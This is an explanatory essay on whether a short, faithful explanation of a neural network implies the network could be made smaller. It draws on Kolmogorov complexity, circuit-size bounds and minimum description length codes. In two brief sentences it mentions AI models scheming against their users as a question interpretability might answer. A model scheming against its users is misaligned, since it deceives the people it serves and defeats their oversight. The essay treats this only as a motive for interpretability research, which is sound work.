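# Does a short, faithful explanation of a neural network imply that the network could be made smaller?

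## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters, together with a fixed recipe for applying them to an input. The input is also a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word of a sentence. The network multiplies the input numbers by parameters, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. It repeats these steps on the results, layer after layer, until it produces an output, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for each possible next word. Most parameters are multipliers, called weights. The weights of today's largest networks take up terabytes of storage.

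Nobody chooses the parameters by hand. They start out random, and a training program nudges them, over a great many examples, in whatever direction lowers the loss, a number for how wrong the outputs are. The loss is an average:

L(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over inputs x drawn from D

In this formula, θ stands for the parameters, f_θ(x) for the network's output on input x, y for the right answer, and ℓ for the penalty when the output differs from y. D is the input distribution, which is how often each input occurs in training or in a test. Because the loss is an average over D, an error on a common input raises it a lot, while the same error on an input that turns up once in a million draws barely changes it.

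The people who train a network can read every number in it and still not understand it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that anyone can then compute whatever they like about the trained network. But nobody could offer a description at a level between such code and a trained network's numbers, which a programmer might use to write a strong Go player without training one. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that looks for such descriptions by tracing how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. The field produces explanations, which are statements of how or why a network produces its outputs, in any language, from prose to code to a mathematical proof.

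Can a very large network have a short one? Many people think not, and their reason is an inference about size:

1. A complete and faithful explanation can replace the network, because anyone who has the explanation can work out the outputs from it.
2. If that explanation is short, the replacement is small. It is in effect a smaller network that does the same job.
3. So if a network has a short, faithful explanation, someone could make the network smaller.

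The claim has an equivalent form, its contrapositive, which is that if nobody can shrink a network without making it worse, the network has no short, faithful explanation. Debaters mostly rely on this version because its premise looks easy to accept. Companies spend heavily on training and running large networks, and would presumably use small ones if they performed as well.

### Who has argued this way

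*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), is a well-known source of the idea that a perfect explanation makes the network redundant. Rudin criticized the practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote, because an explanation completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original, and its owner could throw the original away. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user has no way of telling which case is at hand. Rudin concluded that courts and hospitals should use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. She was not making a point about how far large networks can shrink.

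Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They thought it unlikely that the terabytes of weights in an advanced model could be reduced to an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If such a reduction were possible, they reasoned, it "might suggest" that the model itself could be greatly simplified, making it orders of magnitude more efficient, and that so complex a system had never been needed. They also quoted a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed software that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. Hinton said that if there were simple rules for this, the problem would have been solved long ago. His version also assumes that people would have found the rules if they existed. Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that summaries tend to drop edge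 cases, which are rare inputs, but this objection is separable from the argument about size.

In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël (2023), *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described what very ambitious success in mechanistic interpretability would look like. He guessed that the explanation of all the parts of a model would be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. He was less optimistic in a later comment on Sharkey (2024), *Sparsify*, a research agenda for interpretability. There he suggested that one should perhaps expect a 10-terabyte model to need a "model manual" of around 10 terabytes. Human concepts might cut this by a factor of 100, and the manual might exist only implicitly, with software writing the relevant page in response to questions. He allowed that a reader might not need anything close to a full explanation.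 Another participant in that discussion shared his intuition and added that, if a large rise in loss is acceptable, one can also shorten the description by training a smaller model.

### Checking the estimates

Greenblatt applied his 2023 figure to a network of one trillion parameters and got at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, at 10 bits per word. This assumes one bit per parameter, since 100 million words at 10 bits each make one billion bits, and a thousand times that is one trillion bits. Engineers commonly store parameters at 16 bits each, which at the same ratio gives 1.6 billion words. His "at least" allows for the larger number, and one bit may be a fair guess at the information a parameter holds, but it is still a guess, and the length of the manual scales with it.

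The 2024 figure came with the comparison that 10 terabytes is about 10 million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. That is one megabyte per book, which is roughly right for a plain text file. The novel has about 210,000 words, so each word takes nearly 40 bits, four times the figure in the earlier comment. Both figures are reasonable, but they assume different readers. Forty bits is enough to spell out every letter, while ten is closer to what a receiver needs if they are good at guessing what comes next in English.

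For a network of one trillion parameters the assumptions combine like this:

| Explanation shorter than network by | Bits per parameter | Bits per word | Words | Pages of 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1 | 10 | 100 million | 200,000 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 10 | 1.6 billion | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 40 | 400 million | 800,000 |
| 100 times | 16 | 40 | 4 billion | 8 million |
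| not at all | 16 | 40 | 400 billion | 800 million |

The arithmetic is correct, but the ratios of 100 and 1,000 are judgements, and Greenblatt gave no derivation for either. He credited the saving to concepts the reader already has. That is a plausible mechanism, since someone who knows what a noun is needs only the word, but it gives little indication of how large the saving would be. Both ratios are also far smaller than the one Hendrycks and Hiscott ruled out, a terabyte to a kilobyte, which is a factor of a billion. A person could agree with them entirely and still expect an explanation thousands of times shorter than the network.

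### Faithful in outputs, faithful in mechanism

Rudin's argument depends on the meaning of "faithful", which people use in two senses. An explanation is output-faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network on a stated set of inputs, to a stated accuracy. It is mechanism-faithful if it also matches the steps by which the network reaches those outputs. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, one after another. The formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same total for every n, such as 5,050 when n is 100. The formula is output-faithful but not mechanism-faithful, because the program never multiplies anything.

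Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same line between "behavioural" and "explanatory" faithfulness, and give a testable definition of the second. The explanation must be an algorithm with stages that correspond to the network's layers. It is faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values at each stage are close to the network's values at the corresponding layer. They also want explanations detailed enough to be "runnable", at least as pseudocode that somebody could turn into a working program. The claim involves replacing the network, so it needs an executable explanation, meaning one complete enough to run in the network's place.

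Rudin points out that most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. Because race correlates with both in the data, an explanation such as "arrest predicted because this person is black" could match the predictions rather well but misdescribe how the models make them. Her paper also describes a simple model that can replace a complex one. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts, takes in more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest about as accurately. Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than output-faithfulness, because two models can be right equally often and still disagree about many individual people. The three rules can therefore replace COMPAS for predicting re-arrest without being an explanation of it.

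Researchers have often confused these notions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed how people test explanations of language software and found that they often assume, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The adding program and the formula are a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to a human. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an interpretation is an approximation that loses information and will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They think the useful question is on which tasks and inputs it is faithful enough.

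How much accuracy is enough is harder to say than it looks. A usual yardstick starts from an ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes, for instance by fixing that part's output at its average value. Researchers then put the explanation in the missing part's place. The loss recovered is the share of the damage that this repairs:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

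If ablation raises the loss from 2 to 10 and the explanation brings it back to 2.4, the explanation has recovered 7.6 of the 8 points, or 95%. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 written dialogue between researchers, argued that such a score can still be very far from near-complete understanding. On this scale, the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is already most of the way to GPT-4, its far more capable successor from 2023. The same participant roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98%, measured against a baseline of simple word statistics, would perform like the older GPT-3.5 and so miss what makes GPT-4 better.

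For this reason Greenblatt preferred to measure explanations by pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original training compute that the network had used when its loss matched that of its explained replacement. His standard for a very good explanation was 90% on this measure, and he took this to mean explaining well above 99% of the loss. The two measures can differ greatly. He judged that one well-known study of the parts of an image network that detect curves had explained about 50% of the loss but probably recovered well under 10% of the training compute.

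### Short explanations and small networks

In this claim, an explanation's length means its description length, which is the number of bits needed to state it to a receiver with specified prior knowledge. The definition has to include the receiver because the length depends on what the receiver already knows. The short message "the first million digits of pi" is enough for someone who knows some mathematics and can run a program, but anyone else would need the digits themselves. The gap between 10 and 40 bits per word is a smaller example of the same effect. Some ways of counting, such as the two-part code, add the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to list whatever the rule gets wrong.

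The preference for short explanations is older than neural networks. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) begins with Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. It reports that a growing number of computer scientists now hold that "to understand is to compress", but objects that a stenographer also compresses without illuminating anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make much the same point about a zip file. Both works treat shortness as a mark of good explanations, but not as enough to make an encoding a good explanation.

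A network's size can mean its number of parameters, the bits needed to store them, or the arithmetic steps needed for one run. A network can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Storing a trillion parameters at 4 bits each instead of 16 cuts the storage from two terabytes to half a terabyte but leaves the number of parameters unchanged. A network that uses only a tenth of its parameters on any given input needs far fewer steps than one that has the same number and uses them all. Compressibility is how far one of these quantities can fall before the loss rises by a stated amount.

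Engineers have three main ways to make a network smaller. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The evidence for a claim that a network "cannot be shrunk" is nearly always that one of these methods raised the loss when pushed past some point.

### Why the answer matters

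Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding of large models is a realistic aim, and money and careers depend on the answer. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He described opacity as a problem when the law requires someone to explain a decision, and when a model's biological predictions bring no biological insight. A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that the field should be scaled down and that plans should assume it will not work, partly because of its record and partly because of the argument about size. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has since described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team moved to more modest goals that it can test on today's models. *An Ambitious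 Vision for Interpretability* still defends the larger aim. It compares full mechanistic understanding to a programmer's debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions that printing a few values at a time would miss, and argues that such understanding would help most when outward behaviour cannot settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming against its users.

Part of this dispute is about how much understanding is needed. In the 2023 dialogue, one side held that understanding an important part of a mechanism, or just its gist, may be enough, while the other held that large models require something like 99%. The inference from size is relevant to that more demanding standard. If it is valid, every experiment that fails to shrink a network also sets a lower bound on the length of a complete explanation, so researchers can learn roughly how long the explanation must be before they write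 any of it.

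## Does a short description guarantee a smaller network?

Part of the inference from size is a theorem. It comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures an object by the length of the programs that produce it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p prints x }

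A string of a million zeros has a low K because a one-line loop can print it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the standard conditional version, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to functions, defining K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes f. A trained network computes a function, so it has a K(f).

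Now suppose somebody has an exact executable explanation of a network, E bits long, in some language. An interpreter for that language is itself a program, with a length of c bits. Put the interpreter in front of the explanation and the two together form one program, E + c bits long, that gives the network's output on every input. The shortest such program cannot be longer than this one, so

K(f) ≤ E + c

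The constant c depends on the language and is the same for every network. Equivalently, if K(f) is m bits, every exact executable explanation in that language has at least m − c bits, and this bound is undisputed.

The bound applies to the function a network computes, and the network's weights can be far more complicated than that function. For example, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can be a gigabyte of noise without changing the network's output.

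A counting argument shows that few strings have short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 programs that are at least 10 bits shorter, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 500 has a description that saves 10 bits or more, and fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ has a description that saves 100 bits or more. For almost every long string, the shortest description is within a few bits of the string's own length. But the argument applies to strings picked at random, and training does not pick weights at random, so a trained network could easily be one of the exceptions.

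### Short programs can be slow

K(f) does not depend on how long a program runs, but running time can affect the size of an ordinary feedforward network because each layer runs only once per input. If a program repeats a loop a thousand times, a network that carries out the same steps needs a thousand copies of the loop's contents.

A program's running time puts an upper limit on the number of gates a Boolean circuit needs to do the same computation. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of gates that each compute one bit from at most two others. Suppose the program runs for T steps on a Turing machine, the textbook computer in which a head moves along a tape one cell at a time. The obvious conversion gives each time step a row of gates that holds the whole tape. The head can reach at most T cells, so this takes about T² gates. In 1979, Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer reduced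 this to a constant times T log T gates, a result restated in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025). They rewrite the machine so that its head movements depend only on the input's length, not its content. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) says this multiplies the number of steps by at most about log T. The head's position at each step is then known in advance, so each step needs only a fixed number of gates.

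A 1,000-bit program that runs for a trillion steps therefore becomes a circuit of about 40 trillion gates, up to a constant factor. The circuit still has a short description. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, showed that a version of this circuit is so regular that a very simple program can compute any gate's connections from its name, so the description is exponentially shorter than the circuit.

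A neural network can imitate each gate with a unit or two, so an explanation that runs in T steps guarantees a network with at most some constant times T log T parameters. An ordinary network takes about two arithmetic steps per parameter to run, so an explanation that needs as many steps as the network does not guarantee a smaller one, however short it is. Because the guarantee is only an upper limit, a slow explanation does not show that the network is as small as it can be. A faster program for the same function may exist. The T log T bound also holds for Turing machines with several tapes, but Shalunov notes that converting between models of computer can increase the running time by more than this, in some cases squaring it.

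Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, carried out such a conversion for real network parameters. They defined a small programming language with addition, comparisons, if-statements and for-loops, and proved that any program in it turns into a feedforward network with the same outputs on whole numbers up to a chosen limit. Each variable becomes a unit and each simple statement becomes a layer or two. The test "is x equal to 0?" becomes

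σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x)

where σ replaces negative values with zero. The sum is 1 when x is 0 and 0 for every other whole number. A loop becomes B + 1 identical copies of a block of layers, where B is the largest value any variable can take, and a switch keeps the surplus copies from changing anything. Because the copies are identical, a description can give the block once and say how often to repeat it. For a program with L statements and V variables, the parameters compress to at most a constant times L³V² log B symbols.

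One of their programs tests whether a number up to N is prime. It has 11 statements, 9 variables and values up to N². For N = 1,000, the formula gives about 2 million symbols, times the constant. But the program has three nested loops, two over candidate factors and one that multiplies by repeated addition, so the network contains about 10¹⁸ copies of the innermost block. A list of the primes needs only 504 units, because there are 168 primes below 1,000 and the equality test needs three units for each. The program is the better explanation of what a prime is, but it leads to a vastly larger network. The program stays the same length as N grows, while the list grows almost in proportion to N.

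Some networks avoid the copying by running the same layers repeatedly. For these looped networks, a short program does give few parameters. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers with fixed-precision weights (transformers are the design behind today's language models). The smallest total weight with which such a network can compute f, measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight, approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. The number of nonzero weights cannot exceed that total. The logarithm appears because a nonzero weight carries information through its position in the matrix as well as its value. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights. The total approaches the limit slowly, however, and for a program of that length the construction in Musat's proof would need about 375,000 nonzero weights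 to store the program, plus a fixed number to run it.

Musat sets no limit on running time or memory and leaves the case with limits open. Without those limits, a slow program can use more arithmetic steps instead of more parameters. For ResNets, a common kind of network without loops, *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates a weighted sum of the parameters' sizes to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function. Circuit size accounts for running time, so it is probably a better guide than description length to how small an ordinary network can be.

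### A seed and a training script

A layer's billion weights could all come from a random number generator started with a 64-bit seed. At 16 bits each, the weights take up two gigabytes, but a file with the generator's code and the seed takes up a few kilobytes. Finzi and colleagues describe how the programming library JAX makes its k-th random number by encrypting k with the seed as the key, so a program can produce any single weight when it needs it, without storing the layer. Storage falls by a factor of perhaps a million, but the amount of arithmetic goes up, because each input still has to go through a billion multiplications and the computer must also generate the weights. Whether the layer still has a billion parameters depends on whether one counts the numbers in the file or the numbers in the calculation.

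The other example is less artificial. Anyone can specify a trained network exactly by giving the training code, the training data and the random seed, provided that the training run is reproducible bit for bit. The code is short, but the data usually are not, so this description is short only for a reader who already has the data. Lillicrap and Kording argued that most of the information in a working model comes from the world, which is complicated and probably does not compress well. If a network with a trillion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words, about four characters each), the plain text takes up about 40 terabytes and the weights take up about two.

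DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games without human data. Finzi and colleagues point out that its weights come from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, yet its networks are large. The complete description is short, but using it is extremely slow because the training has to be repeated before it yields a single move. By the usual estimate, a language model needs six arithmetic steps per parameter per token in training and two in use. For the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, getting a first answer from such a description would therefore take 30 trillion times as much computation as a normal run.

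A training script is exact and executable. It also passes Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test for mechanism-faithfulness, because it rebuilds the network and runs it, so all the intermediate values match. But nobody learns from it how the network tells a cat from a dog. Anyone who defines a good explanation by length and faithfulness alone has to accept the script as one.

### Explaining a single property

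Many useful explanations do not specify the whole function. Suppose a network recommends drug doses, and its last operation replaces any dose above 10 milligrams with 10. That operation fully explains why the network never recommends 11 milligrams, whatever the values of its billion weights. The explanation is short and exact, but it can't replace the network because it fits every function whose output never exceeds 10 milligrams. The bound on K(f) therefore does not apply, and the network may be incompressible.

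This matters for the dispute about interpretability because some of the questions people most want answered, such as whether a model is scheming, concern a single property. The inference from size doesn't show that the answer to such a question must be long, but it gives no reason to expect a short one either. The dose limit is easy to explain because one operation enforces it, whereas proving a property that depends on millions of learned weights may require going through most of them.

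### What the reader already knows

"This unit detects French" is 24 characters long. It is a usable explanation for someone who knows French and a useless one for someone who has never come across the language. In the notation of conditional complexity, K(f|r) is small, where r is what the reader knows. The length without the reader obeys

K(f) ≤ K(f|r) + K(r) + c

A replacement that runs without the reader must include whatever part of r it uses, which may be small. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know more than a megabyte about their own language. But telling French from Spanish takes only a small fraction of that, and a table of common letter sequences does it fairly well. If a thousand other units also respond to French words, they can share the table.

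The same reasoning applies to Ryan Greenblatt's guess of an explanation 1,000 times shorter than the model, which would be two gigabytes for two terabytes of weights. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people know about 30,000 categories of objects and possibly megabytes about each. At one megabyte each, that knowledge adds 30 gigabytes, so the replacement would be 32 gigabytes, about 60 times smaller than the network instead of 1,000 times. Judging by these figures, a reader's knowledge can greatly reduce the saving without removing it, but the figures are very rough and leave out everything people know that is not about objects.

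An explanation in English has a worse problem, because it can't run without an interpreter, and only people and large language models can interpret unrestricted English. If the constant c is the size of a large language model, then K(f) ≤ E + c doesn't show whether a large language model can be made smaller. To get a useful bound, someone has to turn the explanation into code and measure the length of the code instead.

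### Short descriptions that nobody can find

The contrapositive starts from the premise that a network cannot shrink, which is hard to prove. No program can compute K(x) for every x, because some candidate programs run forever and no general test can identify them all. Gregory Chaitin proved a stronger result in 1974. For any formal system of mathematics, there is a constant L such that it is impossible to prove within the system that any particular string has complexity greater than L. Finzi and colleagues report that L is often no more than a few thousand, while the largest networks hold terabytes. So if running time does not matter, nobody will be able to prove that a particular large network lacks a short description.

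With a time limit, the question can be answered in principle by trying every shorter program. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines MINKT as the problem of deciding, given a string, a length s and a time t, whether some program of at most s bits prints the string within t steps. Such a program is easy to check by running it, but researchers believe that no efficient method exists for finding one. They have not proved that MINKT is NP-complete, which would make it as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem is the corresponding problem of deciding, given the full table of a function's outputs, whether a circuit of at most s gates computes the function.

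Cryptographers build cases of this kind on purpose. If a random number generator is secure, no fast test can tell its output from real randomness. To someone without the seed, the billion weights look like noise, and no practical compression program will shrink the two-gigabyte file. An attacker could perhaps try all 2⁶⁴ seeds, but a 256-bit seed rules that out. Obfuscators can also produce such cases by rewriting a program into a long, tangled one that gives the same outputs but hides how it works. A network compiled from the tangled program has a short, exact explanation, the original source code, but someone who has only the network has little hope of recovering it. These cases show what is possible, but they are a poor guide to what is typical because ordinary training is not designed to hide anything.

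Difficulties also arise in very simple networks. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studied networks with one layer of hidden units, each of which computes a · tanh(bx + c), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve. An efficient algorithm can remove units without changing the function at all. It drops units that contribute nothing or only a constant, and merges units with the same b and c. For example, 3 · tanh(2x + 1) and 4 · tanh(2x + 1) become 7 · tanh(2x + 1). But exact matches almost never occur by chance, so the practical question is whether small changes to the weights would make the network reducible to a given number of units. Farrugia-Roberts proved that this problem is NP-complete, though good approximations may still exist for the networks people care about.

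Such results depend on assumptions that may turn out to be false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI-based disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of hardness claims had relied on. NP-completeness needs only the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP, which is still open.

Someone who already has a short, fast, exact explanation can still build the small network directly from it. But when engineers cannot prune a network any further, a smaller one may still exist, because pruning may have missed it. Training can also miss small solutions. Shaw and colleagues built a simple transformer by hand for an algorithmic task and designed a training objective that favours it over more complicated solutions. Standard training methods, starting from random weights, still failed to find such solutions.

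### Explanations that are nearly right

Few people expect an explanation of a large network to match it exactly. Suppose one gives the right output on all but a share ε of the possible inputs. The bound then limits the complexity of the explanation's own function, and to get back to the network's function one has to add a list of corrections. With N possible inputs and yes-or-no outputs, stating which ones to correct takes about N · H(ε) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε), so

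K(f) ≤ E + N · H(ε) + c

For a million inputs and an error rate of 1%, the corrections take about 81,000 bits, compared with a million bits for a complete table of answers. For a language model, N is the number of possible texts, which is so large that the formula is useless. But if the explanation is also fast to run, it does guarantee a small network that agrees with the original 99% of the time.

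How much a short description's accuracy tells us depends on the input distribution. About 5% of the numbers below a billion are prime, so "always answer no" agrees with a perfect prime-tester 95% of the time, and a network that computes it needs at most one parameter. Chatterjee and Sudijono mention the extreme case, in which the inputs include no primes. "Always answer no" is then correct on every input, so no test on those inputs could distinguish it from the prime-tester.

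Failing to compress a network also doesn't rule out a short, approximate explanation of it. If engineers cannot halve a network without raising its loss by more than 0.1%, that is evidence at most against equally compact explanations whose loss stays within 0.1% of the network's. An explanation that recovers 95% of the loss could still be a thousand times shorter.

### When the inference is valid

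A short explanation guarantees a smaller replacement if all of these conditions hold:

1. The explanation fixes the network's output on every input in a stated set, to a stated accuracy, and the smaller network only has to match that accuracy on that set.
2. A machine can run the explanation without a person filling anything in.
3. The length E + c includes everything the machine needs, such as the interpreter, any training data and whatever the explanation borrows from the reader's knowledge.
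4. The explanation is smaller than the network by the measure of size in question. For bits of storage, E + c must be less than the size of the network's file. For arithmetic steps, the explanation must take fewer steps per run. For the parameters of a feedforward network, a constant times T log T must be less than their number. In a looped network with no limit on time or memory, a short program is enough to give few nonzero parameters.

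The claim about storage should not be in doubt, because the fourth condition nearly restates its conclusion. The claim about parameters is substantive, and it requires the explanation to be fast. Anyone who argues in the other direction, that a network has no short explanation because attempts to shrink it have failed, also needs evidence that no smaller network has the same accuracy. An experiment with one compression method cannot provide that evidence.

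### A small network can still be opaque

A small network does not always have an explanation people can understand, so the converse is false. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that engineers had reduced networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to about 100,000 free parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 200 kilobytes, less than the text of most novels, and a person could read them all in a few days. Lillicrap and Kording judged that humans cannot understand such compressed networks in any meaningful sense. They also reported that distilled networks in general tend to stay opaque, and judged that even networks that recognize handwritten digits do not readily compress into a form people can follow.

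A helpful explanation can also be longer than the shortest program. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine which squares of a grid are on or off at the next step. Someone with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, because they can run them. People with less computing power do better if they also learn about gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, and what happens when two of them collide. These facts follow from the rules and make the description longer, but they let the reader predict what the grid will do without working through every step.

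## What does minimum description length measure in a trained network?

No practical procedure yields the Kolmogorov complexity of a large network, so anyone who wants a figure has to settle on a particular code and count its bits. The usual guide is the minimum description length principle, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978. Given several models of the same data, the principle picks the one with the smallest total:

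total length = L(model) + L(data | model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the data to somebody who already has the model. A message containing the model followed by the data is called a two-part code. If the model gives an outcome probability p, describing that outcome takes −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. For a network that outputs probabilities, the second term is therefore the training loss, measured in bits, times the number of examples.

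Suppose a weather station has a record of 1,000 days, 100 of them wet. Without any model, each day takes one bit. A model with a single number, "10% of days are wet", cuts the record to 469 bits. But wet days come in runs: 55% of the days after a wet day are wet, and only 5% of the days after a dry one. A model with these two numbers cuts the record to 357 bits. If each number takes 10 bits to state, the totals are as follows, with the same frequencies assumed for a shorter record of 50 days:

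| Model | Bits for the model | Total for 50 days | Total for 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| One frequency | 10 | 33 | 479 |
| Two frequencies | 20 | 38 | 377 |

The longer model loses on 50 days and wins on 1,000. Its second number pays for itself after about 90 days.

Ten bits per number is more than necessary. The uncertainty of a frequency estimated from n days shrinks like 1/√n, and digits finer than that uncertainty add nothing, so about ½ log₂ n bits are enough, or 5 bits for 1,000 days. A model with d parameters therefore needs about (d/2) log₂ n bits. This classical estimate is usually far too high for a neural network.

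### Codes for a network's weights

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied the two-part code to neural networks. In its setup, a sender has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights, followed by corrections to the network's outputs. Hinton and van Camp expected a network to do well on new inputs if its weights held much less information than the outputs it had to fit.

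They thought it wasteful to send every weight to the same precision, since some weights can be quite wrong without much effect on the predictions. In their scheme each weight is a bell curve, and the number of bits charged for it depends on how far that curve departs from one the receiver expected beforehand. The sender uses random bits to pick a definite value from the curve, but these aren't counted because the receiver can recover them by repeating the training. A weight takes no bits if its curve matches the expected one, and about 3.3 bits if its curve has the same centre but is 16 times narrower. A standard number format takes 32.

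*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several such codes on two standard sets of labelled images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs. The receiver has the images, and the sender has to convey the labels. The lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
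|---|---|---|
| No model, ten equally likely labels | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after practical compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Weights confined to a few random directions | over 9.28 | over 92.8 |
| Bell curves (variational code) | 22 to 24 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The entries marked "over" leave out the corrections, so the true totals are higher. The rows also come from different networks, some much less accurate than others. The random-directions code for MNIST needs only 290 numbers, but it describes a network that gets 90% of test images right, against 99.5% for the network behind the prequential code. Even so, the choice of code greatly affects the result. With the codes in the second and third rows, a neural network gives a longer description of the labels than using no model at all, while with the code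 in the last row it gives a much shorter one.

The prequential code sends the training labels without sending any weights. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model. Sender and receiver then train identical networks on those labels, and the sender uses its network to encode the next batch, which takes few bits if the predictions are good. Both retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the same final network as the sender.

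Blier and Ollivier's total of 4,100 bits is about 500 bytes, but nobody has a 500-byte network that reads handwriting. The code is short only because the receiver already has the images. Decoding it, like running the training script in the previous section, produces a network of the original size.

The code measures how much regularity the network has learned. Networks of this kind can memorize random labels, and the file of weights is then as large as it is with the true labels. But no code can shorten random labels by more than a few bits. When Blier and Ollivier trained with the bell-curve code, information in the weights made up about half the total length with the true labels and fell to zero with random labels.

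Blier and Ollivier also proposed measuring the model's share of the prequential code by taking the code's total length and subtracting the length of the same labels encoded with the final network. Treating this difference as the model's share was only an interpretation, because every bit of the code is used to encode labels. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the average difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, for a receiver who has the inputs and knows how likely the training procedure is to produce each possible set of parameters. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and a version with 100 labels, the difference also had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images.

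### When many parameter settings give the same function

The classical estimate of (d/2) log₂ n assumes that different parameter settings give different functions, and that any small change to the parameters has a measurable effect. Neural networks violate both assumptions. For example, doubling all the incoming weights of a unit that replaces negative values with zero, and halving its outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Bits that distinguish these settings are useless to a receiver who only wants the function.

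Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, worked out what the description length should be instead. They used singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models with this kind of redundancy. It starts from a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of all the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

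Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance gets tighter, so it takes few extra bits to point to a good enough setting. Three losses with two parameters each show the effect:

| Loss near its minimum | Settings with the lowest loss | λ | Extra bits to cut a small error 16-fold |
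|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | one point | 1 | 4 |
| w₁² | a line | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | two crossing lines | 1/4 | 1 |

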